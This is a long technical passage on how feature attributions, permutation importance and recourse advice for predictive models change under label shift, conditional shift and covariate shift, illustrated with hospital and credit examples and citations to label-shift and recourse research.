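Because c does not depend on the input x, the correct log-odds change by the same amount for everybody. In the epidemic, c = log(3/7) − log(1/9) = 1.35. The log-odds of disease rise from −0.81 to 0.54 for patients with the symptom and from −3.58 to −2.23 for patients without it. The gap between the two groups stays at 2.77, the logarithm of the odds ratio of 16. The gap between their probabilities nearly doubles, from 0.281 to 0.535, because the same change in log-odds changes a probability much more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

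### Shapley values on the two scales

Suppose the hospital corrects its model for the epidemic by adding c to every output on the log-odds scale. With the same reference distribution D as before, the average prediction for any set S of revealed features becomes

v_T(S) = E_{R∼D}[ f(x_S, R_−S) + c ] = v_S(S) + c

Shapley values are built from differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and c cancels out of each one, so the attributions stay the same and only their starting point, the average prediction, changes. This holds for any number of features, including correlated and interacting ones. It also holds for conditional Shapley values if the conditional distributions that supply the missing features stay fixed. Reusing the attributions doesn't require knowing q. If the old model was wrong about the source, though, the attributions still contain that error.

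On the probability scale, the correction changes the attributions even with a fixed reference. If the analyst also draws new reference data from the target, the log-odds attributions change too:

| For a patient with the symptom | Before the epidemic | Corrected model, old reference | Corrected model, new reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds attribution | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| Probability attribution | 0.208 | 0.396 | 0.332 |
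| Weight of evidence | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

With the new reference, the log-odds attribution falls from 0.74 × 2.77 to 0.62 × 2.77 because more of the comparison group has the symptom. As under covariate shift, the difference in attribution between a patient with the symptom and one without stays at 2.77. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a similar result for weighted naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up a separate log-odds contribution for each feature. For each feature, the Shapley value differs from that contribution by the same amount for every individual.

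A change in the base rate can even reverse the order of probability attributions. Suppose a patient's risk is 50%. In a fixed comparison group, three quarters of the people differ from her only in feature A and have a risk of 25%. The other quarter differ from her only in feature B and have a risk of 1.2%. Feature A's attribution is then 0.75 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.19, and feature B's is 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.012) = 0.12. If the base rate rises from 10% to 50%, everyone's odds are nine times as high, and the three risks become 90%, 75% and 10%. A's attribution falls to 0.11 and B's rises to 0.20. On the log-odds scale, A's is 0.82 and B's is 1.10 both before and after the change. The two scales can therefore rank features differently for a single model even before any shift, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found when it compared feature rankings.

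Base rates often change unevenly across groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a disease whose frequency changes differently in different age groups, while the distribution of symptoms given illness and age stays the same. The constant c then becomes a function of age. On the log-odds scale, with a fixed reference group, this changes only the marginal Shapley value of age. If the odds of disease triple only among older people, and 20% of the reference group is older, an older patient's attribution for age rises by 0.8 × log 3 = 0.88.

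Most of the other methods follow the same pattern. The constant c drops out of the gradient of the log-odds. The gradient of the probability is the log-odds gradient times P(1−P), where P is the predicted probability, so it changes when P does. For a patient whose risk goes from 0.027 to 0.097, P(1−P) more than triples. A partial dependence curve of the log-odds moves up by c without changing shape. In a linear surrogate fitted to log-odds at the same points, only the intercept changes, increasing by c.

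Permutation importance measures prediction error, so it can change with the base rate even if the model outputs log-odds. For a model with the correct probabilities, the importance rises from 0.030 before the epidemic to 0.135 during it. The hospital can calculate the new value from its old records by giving each ill person a weight of q/p = 3 and each healthy person a weight of (1−q)/(1−p) = 0.78. The weighted records have the correct share of people with symptoms, 0.38, and an effective sample size that is 69% of the original. Unlike the log-odds attributions, this calculation requires the new base rate.

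### Measuring evidence without a reference group

The last row of the table stays the same even when the analyst starts again with new data. The weight of evidence for a patient with the symptom is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Subtracting the log-odds of the base rate from the patient's own log-odds gives the same number, both in ordinary times (−0.81 + 2.20) and in the epidemic (0.54 + 0.85). *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes explanations of this kind. It criticizes methods that explain the final probability because they mix information about base rates with information about the input.

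A log-odds SHAP value differs from the weight of evidence because it starts from a different average. SHAP averages the patients' log-odds, which gives −2.86 before the epidemic. That corresponds to a probability of 5.4%, although 10% of people have the disease. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that this discrepancy tends to grow as the classes become more unequal.

For several features, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, divide the total weight of evidence among them. The evidence in a set S of features is

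V(S) = log[ P(x_S|Y=1) / P(x_S|Y=0) ]

Averaging what each feature adds to V over all orders in which the features can be added gives values that sum to the total evidence. V doesn't include a base rate, so label shift doesn't change these values. A feature's conditional weight of evidence is what it adds when all the other features are already known. If the same delinquency record appears twice, each copy has a conditional weight of zero because the other already provides the same information, but averaging over orders gives each copy half of the record's evidence.

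These measures describe the world, and an analyst has to estimate them. In a simulation of credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov got better estimates from the full model's predicted probabilities than from separate models trained on outcomes, provided the full model was accurate. Like conditional Shapley values, the measures can attribute importance to features that the model ignores, so a lender could not give them to a rejected applicant as the reasons for the score.

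### Estimating the new base rate without diagnoses

Anyone who needs correct probabilities has to know q. Given q and the old model's probability s, the corrected probability for label shift is

P_T(Y=1|x) = (q/p) s / [ (q/p) s + ((1−q)/(1−p)) (1−s) ]

For s = 0.308 and the epidemic's base rates, this gives 0.632. When the new cases have no diagnoses, analysts can estimate q from the model's outputs in two main ways.

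The confusion-matrix method uses the classifier's error rates on source data. Lipton and colleagues call their version black box shift estimation and trace the idea to epidemiology in the 1960s. Suppose a classifier flags everyone with the symptom. It flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, and label shift leaves both rates alone. The share of flagged people in the target is then 0.8q + 0.2(1−q). During the epidemic this share is 0.38, so

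q = (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30

With more than two outcomes, the same calculation requires inverting the matrix of error rates. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but its outputs must distinguish the outcomes, and every outcome in the target must also occur in the source. Noise affects the estimate more when the classifier distinguishes the outcomes poorly. With 100 new patients, the standard error of the estimate above is about 0.08. If the classifier flagged 55% of ill people and 45% of healthy ones, it would be about 0.5, too large for the estimate to be useful. If an estimate is negative, Lipton and colleagues set the corresponding weight to zero.

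Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate q with expectation-maximization (EM). EM corrects every new patient's probability using the current guess for q, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats. In the epidemic example, the guesses start at 0.10, rise to 0.134, 0.168, 0.200 and 0.226, and approach 0.30. The 0.134 is the prevalence that covariate shift would imply, because it is the average of the model's uncorrected probabilities.

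Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on three medical data sets, using equal numbers from each class, and applied them to samples with a true base rate of 20%. EM estimated the base rate at 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, compared with 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5% for the confusion-matrix method. On the diabetes data, correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% reached with the true base rate. Using an estimate of 24.8% instead of 20% adds 0.28 to everybody's log-odds, but doesn't change log-odds attributions with a fixed reference.

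EM relies more heavily on the model's probabilities. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, prove that it converges to the right answer if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. With a calibrated classifier, for example, 30% of the cases given a 0.3 probability of illness turn out to be ill. EM can do worse than the confusion-matrix method when the network is uncalibrated, but after calibration its mean squared error can be 2 to 10 times lower. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method that needs a weaker form of calibration and report better results than EM on two standard image collections.

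Both methods fail if P(X|Y) has also changed. Suppose a new variant of the disease produces the symptom in only 60% of cases. If the true prevalence is 30%, the share of people with the symptom is 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.32, and both methods estimate a prevalence of 20%. This error is undetectable from the counts, because a prevalence of 20% would produce the same share under the old error rates.

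The old attributions are also wrong, and a better estimate of q wouldn't fix them. The log-odds gap between patients with and without the symptom has fallen from 2.77 to log 6 = 1.79, so the correct attribution with the old reference is 1.33 instead of 2.05. With several features, a mismatch may be detectable. To check for one, Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source records by the estimated change in base rates and comparing the resulting inputs with the target's. They also note that an unobserved variable that affects both X and Y rules out exact label shift.

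### Models trained on balanced classes

Developers often create a label shift themselves. When one outcome is rare, they may train on equal numbers of both so that the model doesn't perform poorly on the rare one. If the hospital does this, its model gives a probability of 0.80 with the symptom and 0.20 without it. With the hospital's real population as the reference, the symptom's probability attribution is 0.74 × 0.60 = 0.44, more than twice the correct 0.208. Its log-odds attribution is still correct at 2.05, but falls to 1.39 if the analyst takes the reference from the balanced training data, where half the people have the symptom. To explain a balanced model, the analyst therefore needs log-odds attributions and reference data in which the outcomes have their real frequencies.

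This correction works only if balancing leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Randomly removing majority cases does leave it unchanged, apart from sampling error. SMOTE instead creates artificial minority cases by interpolating between real ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that the base-rate formula did not fix the probabilities of gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE. Their average calibration error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes P(X|Y=1). The average is weak evidence for this, because the error was already 0.082 without any resampling, and the formula could not have removed that part. On census data, the correction raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082, which is stronger evidence.

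Experimental evidence on explanations is limited. Liu compared SHAP importance rankings with and without SMOTE on one data set of 1,000 borrowers and found a rank correlation of 0.96. However, the classes were only mildly unequal, at 70% and 30%, and an average over many borrowers can hide large changes for individuals. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports that, for a random forest, SMOTE hardly changed an index of explanation stability on one business data set (0.961 to 0.962) but lowered it from 0.943 to 0.770 on another, where 16.1% of cases were positive.

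*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 30 models on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features. With equal classes, the order of importance was unstable between models for 7 of the 20 pairs of features within a group. With a class ratio of 1 to 3, it was unstable for 19 pairs, and with a ratio of 1 to 5, for all 20. According to the paper, a small minority class provides less information, so more models can fit almost equally well while using the features differently.

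All three experiments change the training data and fit new models. None of them keeps P(X|Y) fixed, changes the base rate where the model is used, and compares attributions on the two scales. The support for carrying over log-odds attributions therefore comes from the derivation, and in practice it depends on how nearly P(X|Y) stays the same.

### Counterfactuals when the threshold moves

A counterfactual explanation depends on where the decision changes. If a model flags cases whose probability is at least t, the corrected model flags a case when

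ℓ_S(x) + c ≥ log[t/(1−t)]

This is the same as lowering the old model's log-odds threshold by c. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with one feature that is normally distributed in each class, with means of 1.5 and −1.5. With a variance of 0.5, the log-odds are 6x when the classes are equally common. If the first class grows to 80% of cases, c is log 4, and the point at which the two classes are equally likely moves from 0 to −0.23. A case at −0.50 then has to rise by only 0.27 to change class, instead of 0.50. This changes the advice about how far the feature must rise, but not the feature's log-odds attribution with a fixed reference.

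Whether old advice still works depends on what the organization does. If it changes neither the model nor the threshold, the advice will still produce the promised decision, though the probabilities will be out of date. If it corrects the probabilities but keeps the threshold t, the recommended change may be too large or too small. If it corrects the probabilities and raises the log-odds threshold by c, every decision stays the same.

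Attributions can depend on the threshold too. Regulation B, an American credit rule, allows lenders to find the reasons for a rejection by comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed. If default becomes more common and the lender corrects its scores without moving the cutoff, different people will narrowly pass. That changes the reference data, so even log-odds attributions can change. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, choosing different passing applicants for the comparison changed the main reason for one rejection from a recent serious delinquency to the use of credit.

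## Do explanations survive a change in the link between inputs and outcomes?

When doctors adopt the stricter diagnostic criteria, only 10% of patients with the symptom count as ill, compared with 30.8% before. The hospital's model still gives these patients a probability of 0.308, and 26% of all patients still have the symptom. Shapley values depend only on the model and the reference inputs, so the symptom's attribution is still 0.74 × (0.308 − 0.027) = 0.208. The same calculation with the new probabilities gives 0.74 × (0.10 − 0.027) = 0.054, so the explanation describes the model as accurately as before but now overstates how much the symptom raises the probability of illness.

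Shapley values are linear in the function they explain, so the gap of 0.154 between the two attributions is the attribution of the model's error. Gradients, partial dependence curves, surrogates and counterfactuals also depend only on the model and the inputs, so they don't change either. The repairs for covariate shift don't help, because new reference data have the same distribution as the old and every importance weight is 1. The log-odds scale protects attributions against a change in the base rate, but it doesn't help here either. The model's log-odds attribution stays at 2.05, while the correct one falls to 1.03 because the odds ratio has dropped from 16 to 4.

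The attribution still correctly explains why the model flagged a patient, but a doctor who uses it to judge how strongly the symptom indicates the disease gets a number almost four times too large.

### What changes once outcomes arrive

Permutation importance measures prediction error, so it does react to a change in P(Y|X). For the symptom model, with squared error and p as the share of patients with the symptom, it equals

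PFI = 2p(1−p) × [f(1) − f(0)] × [P(Y=1|X=1) − P(Y=1|X=0)]

The model determines the first bracket, and the population determines the second. Both brackets were 0.281 before the new criteria. The second bracket is now 0.073, which lowers the importance from 0.030 to 0.008.

| | Before | New criteria, old model | New criteria, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability with the symptom | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.10 |
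| Real probability with the symptom | 0.308 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of the symptom | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.054 |
| Permutation importance | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Mean squared error | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.043 |

The old model's squared error falls from 0.075 to 0.054, although its probability for patients with the symptom is now three times too high. Fewer people count as ill, which makes outcomes easier to predict, and this lowers the error more than the outdated probability raises it. A hospital that monitored only the squared error would see an improvement. It would notice the problem only by comparing the old model with one trained on new diagnoses.

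An analyst needs outcomes from the target to detect these changes. A lender may wait months or years to learn who defaults, and until then it can compute permutation importance only on the old data. The Shapley value changes only when the hospital retrains its model, which may be long after the criteria changed. If the hospital retrains on equal numbers of old and new records, the symptom's attribution becomes 0.131, which is wrong for both periods.

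### Why the link changes

One cause of conditional shift is a change in the mechanism that connects inputs and outcomes. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) presents a method for finding the features behind such a shift. Its results on medical data indicate that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with hospitalization for COVID-19 after the Omicron variant appeared. An explanation of a model trained before Omicron would still give respiratory failure its old weight.

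The stricter criteria differ because they change the definition of the label. The patients' bodies work the same way as before, and 0.208 is still the right attribution for the disease as doctors used to define it. The changing meaning of "diabetes", which Kellis mentions, is another example because better tests, new biomarkers and a revised definition can all change who receives the diagnosis. Whether an explanation is outdated therefore depends on which definition it should describe.

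The link can also change because X leaves out a variable. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points when they applied it in Puerto Rico. The link differed most among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census database. The drop shrank to 2.1 points. For South Dakota, adding the same variable brought no significant improvement.

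Liu and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. But if they are right about language, the amount by which a degree raises the first model's predicted income would apply only where a similar share of graduates speak English as in California, even though an explanation of the model could be accurate about that amount.

The last cause is a change in the mix of contexts, such as the share of patients who come from each hospital. Suppose a symptom is equally common at two hospitals, and a patient who has it is ill with probability 0.2 at hospital A and 0.6 at hospital B. If 80% of patients come from A and 20% from B, the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. If the proportions reverse, it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. Neither hospital has changed, but a model that learned 0.28 from the old pool will badly underestimate the risk in the new one.

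Suppose that at each hospital, 26% of patients have the symptom and 2% of those without it are ill. When the mix changes, the pooled attribution for a patient with the symptom should rise from 0.19 to 0.37. The attribution is 0.13 within hospital A and 0.43 within hospital B, so the pooled figure didn't describe either hospital even before the change.

The hospital is another variable missing from X. If the developers add it as a feature, the model can predict 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B, and both predictions remain correct when the mix changes. For a patient with the symptom at B, the marginal Shapley values are 0.31 for the symptom and 0.20 for the hospital when the old mix is the reference. With the new mix, they are 0.40 and 0.05. The attributions still change, but the shift is now a covariate shift, so the analyst can update them without new diagnoses. Recording the hospital doesn't help with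 patients from a third hospital, where nobody has observed P(Y|X).

### A new scanner

New equipment often changes P(X|Y) without changing how common the disease is, which is class-conditional shift. Suppose X is now a shadow on a scan that appears as often as the symptom did, in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones. The hospital then buys a more sensitive scanner. It still shows a shadow in 80% of ill people, but it also picks up harmless spots, so it now shows one in 40% of healthy people.

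The share of scans with a shadow rises from 26% to 44%. A patient with a shadow is now ill with probability 0.08/0.44 = 0.18, and a patient without one with probability 0.02/0.56 = 0.036. P(X) and P(Y|X) have both changed, so the old explanation relies on an outdated comparison group and an outdated model. Using new scans as the reference corrects the comparison group and lowers the attribution from 0.208 to 0.157. Reaching the correct value of 0.082 also requires a new model.

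The corrections for label shift fail here, as they do with the new variant of the disease. The confusion-matrix method would estimate the prevalence at 40%, when it is still 10%.

Kellis lists several practical responses to changes in how features arise: reprocessing the images, converting old and new data to a common format, dropping the features that don't transfer, and adding artificial noise during training. Conversion works if the new images contain the same information in another form. If the scanner made every image brighter by a known amount, undoing the change would restore the model and its explanation. But if the hospital recorded only whether there was a shadow, no conversion can separate the harmless spots from the shadows that the old scanner would have shown.

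### How common is conditional shift?

Liu and colleagues examined five data sets, three from the American census and two on traffic. They took the best gradient-boosting model for each source and divided its loss of accuracy in the target into a part due to P(X) and a part due to P(Y|X). To separate the parts, they compared the two links on inputs that are reasonably common in both places. They selected seven pairs to represent different patterns:

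| Prediction | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y∣X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| High income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
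| High income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the shift in the last pair by sampling people of different ages, because natural covariate shifts were hard to find in these data.

Conditional shift caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the 169 pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives the share with mainly conditional shift as 80%.) It is unclear which pairs these are, because the paper describes them both as all the pairs in its main settings and as pairs that lost more than 8 points. One of the selected pairs lost only 6.4. If the percentages cover only large losses, they overstate how common conditional shift is overall, because covariate shift often does little harm to accuracy.

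*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an extended version last revised in 2025, covers eight data sets and 172 pairs and again finds that conditional shift is the most common. However, on five benchmarks often used to compare demographic groups, Liu and colleagues found that models trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as models trained for that group.

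Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables make conditional shift common in tabular data. A photograph or a sentence usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, but a row of census data leaves out much of what determines an income. None of the five data sets is medical, but the results are still a reason not to assume covariate shift by default for tabular models, because an analyst who assumes it will recompute the reference and leave the larger error uncorrected.

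### Gene activity on day 2 and day 7

Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared both predictions and SHAP rankings in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. They studied human cells containing Cas13d, a tool for silencing genes. They used the abundance of about 252,000 RNA transcripts (the copies cells make of their genes) to predict a response score for each transcript. The scores came from the difference between day 7 and day 2 in one cell line, and they used the same scores in every test.

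A linear model trained and tested on that cell line on day 2 achieved a rank correlation of 0.44 with the score. It still achieved 0.40 when trained on another cell line, but only 0.01 when trained on day 2 and tested on day 7. The correlation between abundance and the score also nearly disappeared, going from −0.47 on day 2 to −0.001 on day 7. Like permutation importance, this correlation uses the outcome, so it can reveal a change in the link.

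The SHAP comparison is much weaker evidence. Shoeibi and colleagues rate the agreement between rankings as "High" across cell lines and "Moderate" across days, without giving numbers. The model has only two features, a transcript's abundance and its rank by abundance within the sample, so their order can only stay the same or reverse. Because both features are versions of the same measurement, their order mainly reflects how much the model relies on one version over the other. In addition, a fixed model's SHAP values can change only if the inputs do.

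Even the collapse after day 2 has several possible explanations. The laboratory used a different type of RNA sequencing on day 7, so the equipment problem described in the previous section may have contributed. The score is day 7 activity minus day 2 activity, and this subtraction probably produces some of the negative correlation on day 2. When Shoeibi and colleagues recomputed the scores so that no transcript contributed to its own score, the transfer between cell lines also failed, with a rank correlation of −0.21 for the linear model.

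### Advice that people act on later

Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. A rejected borrower may spend a year saving, and whether that gets her the loan depends on the model the bank uses when she reapplies. As under label shift, the advice keeps working if the bank keeps its outdated model, but it may fail if the bank retrains.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often that happens. They trained a model on one data set and generated advice for everyone it rejected. They then trained a model of the same type on a second data set and counted how many people it would still reject after they followed the advice exactly. The table gives the results for a method that looks for the nearest input with a favourable decision.

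| Model | Bail, 1978 → 1980 | School grades, Jordan → Kuwait | Credit, original → corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

The models' accuracy did not indicate that the advice would fail. The logistic regression for bail was right in 94% of cases on the old data, and its replacement was right in 95% on the new data, but almost all the advice failed. Another method, which recommends only feature values already present in the data, did no better overall. For the support vector machine, that method's advice failed 3% of the time on the bail data and 100% of the time on the credit data, almost the reverse of the figures in the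 table.

Rawal and colleagues kept the training procedure the same, so they attribute all the differences between the old and new models to the data shift. But models trained on two samples from the same population also differ. The school data contain only 129 students from Jordan and 122 from Kuwait, so some of that advice would probably have failed even without a shift.

The real data sets may also combine several kinds of shift. Rawal and colleagues separated two of them in simulations, either changing the rule that connected two features to the outcome or moving the features' average while keeping the rule. Recourse failed in both cases, usually more often when the shift was larger, although moving the average in one direction did no harm. Recourse can therefore fail under covariate shift too. The nearest successful input lies just past the decision boundary, so retraining can put that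 input on the wrong side by moving the boundary only slightly.

For a linear model, Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for this. They assume that the distance by which advice overshoots the boundary follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ. If the boundary then moves by δ against the applicants, the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−ρδ)

A move of 0.5 invalidates 39% of the advice when the average overshoot is 1, and 22% when it is 2. Advice that takes less effort to follow is easier to invalidate because it overshoots less, and most recourse methods look for the advice that takes the least effort.

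Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, build the overshoot in deliberately. Their method shares the abbreviation ROAR with the unrelated remove-and-retrain test. For a model with weights w, it looks for the input x″ that minimizes

max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ( f_{w+δ}(x″), 1 ) + λ c(x, x″)

Here Δ is a set of possible changes to the weights, ℓ is small when the changed model accepts the applicant, and c measures the effort of moving from x to x″. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst change for the current advice and improving the advice under that change.

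For example, suppose a lender accepts applicants when x₁ + x₂ is at least 10, and the next model's weights may be up to 10% smaller. Under the current model, an applicant at (4, 4) needs to raise each feature by 1. To be safe under the next model, she needs a total of 11.1, so she has to raise each by 1.56, which is 56% more. An applicant at (1, 1) has to raise each by 4.56 instead of 4, which is only 14% more. The extra increase is proportionally largest for people who were close to acceptance, and those who want to be safe have to make it even if the model never changes.

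On lending and education data, Upadhyay and colleagues report that 67–100% of the recommended changes still worked after the model was retrained, and that the changes were not substantially larger. They also prove an upper bound on the extra distance a person must move, but it is loose. One of its terms is D√(log(1/η)/2), where D is the largest distance between any two inputs and η is the probability that the bound fails. For η = 0.05 this term is 1.22 D, which is farther than any applicant could have to move. The protection also covers only model changes within Δ, which the method assumes are small. A new definition of default could easily change the model by more than that.

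Later work, such as *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025), aims for lasting advice from the start. Over time, the advice can itself cause a shift, which a fixed Δ doesn't capture. If a lender has money for 20 loans and 30 rejected applicants all raise their scores to just above the cutoff, the lender can't accept them all and has to raise the cutoff. A lender could avoid the problem of retraining by promising to judge returning applicants by the old model for a fixed period, but it would then have to make some decisions it now considers wrong.

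### Do causal features make explanations stable?

A common proposal is to build models only on invariant features, those for which P(Y|X) is the same in every context. Causes of the outcome are the usual candidates, for the reasons Schölkopf and colleagues gave. Proponents argue that if the model is stable, its explanations will be too.

Kellis gives an example in which leaving out a feature works well. Hospitals differ in how readily doctors order laboratory tests for patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A model that treats an ordered test as a sign of sepsis learns one hospital's habits, and an explanation that attributes the prediction to the order won't hold at a hospital where doctors order the test for everyone. Removing test orders from the model's inputs removes this problem.

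But attributions can change even when the relation is invariant. In the earlier example with age, 42% of older people and 2% of younger people have the disease in both populations, and a model that uses only age is correct in both. When the share of older people rises from 20% to 70%, the attribution to age for an older patient falls from 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 to 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12. Invariance keeps the explanation true of the world for a given reference population, but that population still has to be current.

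The model also becomes less informative. It gives an older patient with the symptom a probability of 0.42, whereas age and symptom together give 0.743. Accepting this loss makes sense if a new scanner or new testing habits are likely to change how the disease shows up, but if only the age mix is likely to change, the hospital discards useful evidence without any benefit.

Even when an input causes the outcome, the link between them can change because of a new treatment, a new definition of the outcome or a missing variable. Education is presumably a cause of income, yet college graduates were among the people for whom the link between inputs and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico.

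Advice based on a causal model can also fail after the lender's model is retrained. Rawal and colleagues tested such a method on the credit data, for which they had a causal model of the features. The advice failed for 96% of people when the lender's model was a random forest, 12.5% when it used gradient-boosted trees and none when it was a logistic regression. The causal model described how changing one feature would affect the others, but it did not restrict the lender's model to invariant features. The results are therefore evidence against relying on causal advice to survive retraining, but they don't settle whether invariant predictors would help.

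Finding invariant features requires assumptions about how the data arose. Some methods look for features that have the same distribution in every context. Kellis points out that this makes sense when the context affects only misleading features, but not when it also affects the causes. In the age example, such a method would reject age because the populations differ in age, even though age has the stable relation to the disease. When the context affects the causes, a method should instead require that the outcome not depend on the context once the features are known.

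General-purpose methods have done poorly in benchmarks. Kellis cites WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts, where existing algorithms did not perform substantially better than ordinary training, though the tests provided no information about what had caused each shift. Wang and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness to shift did no better than standard methods on tabular data.

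Any such search is also limited to testing invariance across contexts with known outcomes. In the gene study's main analysis, comparing the two cell lines on day 2 would have suggested that abundance was a fairly stable predictor, and only the day 7 samples contradicted this.

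## Can one tell which kind of shift has happened?

Symptom counts alone can't distinguish the walk-in clinic from the epidemic, even with more patients. In both, 38% of people have the symptom, but 13.4% are ill at the clinic and 30% in the epidemic.

The same ambiguity affects estimates of accuracy. A model that flags everyone with the symptom misclassifies 20% of people in the source, 28% after the covariate shift and 20% after the label shift. Under the stricter diagnostic criteria it misclassifies 25%, although the inputs haven't changed.

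Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an analyst who knows P_S(X,Y) and P_T(X) perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible P_T(Y|X). Assuming covariate shift does this by keeping P(Y|X) from the source, provided that every target input also occurs there. Assuming label shift does it by keeping P(X|Y), which the analyst can use to estimate the new base rate and then correct the probabilities. The two assumptions generally give different accuracies for the same data, so no single method of estimating accuracy can be right for every shift.

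Garg and colleagues propose a method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. It then uses the share of target cases below that threshold as its estimate of the target error. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the proof applies to this method too, and under the stricter criteria it would still estimate the target error at 20%.

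### Why reweighting is not a safe default

An analyst who cannot identify the shift might weight the source records to resemble the target as a precaution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how this can backfire. In one version of its example, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The learner can choose only a cutoff, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cutoff on the source is 0.7, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.9.

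Suppose all target inputs lie above 0.9. If their outcomes are still 1, the source classifier gets every target case wrong, and weighting corrects all of these errors. If their outcomes have changed to 0, the source classifier is right about every target case, and weighting makes it wrong about all of them. The learner has the same source records and target inputs either way.

Covariate shift holds only in the first version, but Ben-David and colleagues prove that assuming it isn't enough to solve the problem. Source and target inputs can alternate along a line without coinciding. The two input distributions are then almost the same by the paper's measure of distance, but because they share no inputs, no target outcome can contradict the source's P(Y|X). For any learning algorithm and any sample size, some set of target outcomes gives the algorithm at least an even chance of misclassifying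 at least half the target cases. It is enough to assume both that the input distributions are similar and that some simple classifier works well on source and target.

The construction is artificial, but data with many features resemble it because the same input rarely occurs twice. With a single yes-or-no symptom, the covariate shift assumption does determine the target's disease rate. The assumption still has to come from outside the data, for example from knowing why people came to the clinic.

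### Tests on inputs alone

Even without outcomes, we can test whether the inputs have changed. The null hypothesis is P_S(X) = P_T(X). A two-sample test measures the difference between old and new inputs and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. Analysts usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

The simplest approach tests each feature separately. For a continuous feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap D between the two cumulative distributions, meaning the shares of cases at or below each value. With n old and m new cases, the rejection rule in Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes, is at the 5% level

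D > 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm))

With K features, analysts often apply the Bonferroni correction, reporting a shift only if some feature's p-value is below 0.05/K. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but makes small changes harder to detect.

Testing features one at a time misses changes in how they combine. Suppose half of next year's life jacket customers are still tall and half are still heavy, but height no longer goes with weight. Each feature has the same distribution as before, so testing it alone can't reveal the change. A kernel test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by comparing all the features together. It checks whether cases from the same period are more similar to each other than to cases from the other period.

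The analyst can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of a pool with equal numbers of both, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the expected accuracy is 50%. In the symptom example, the best possible rule guesses "new" for people with the symptom and is right 56% of the time. With 1,000 held-out cases, 56% accuracy is clearly better than chance, but with 100 the test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

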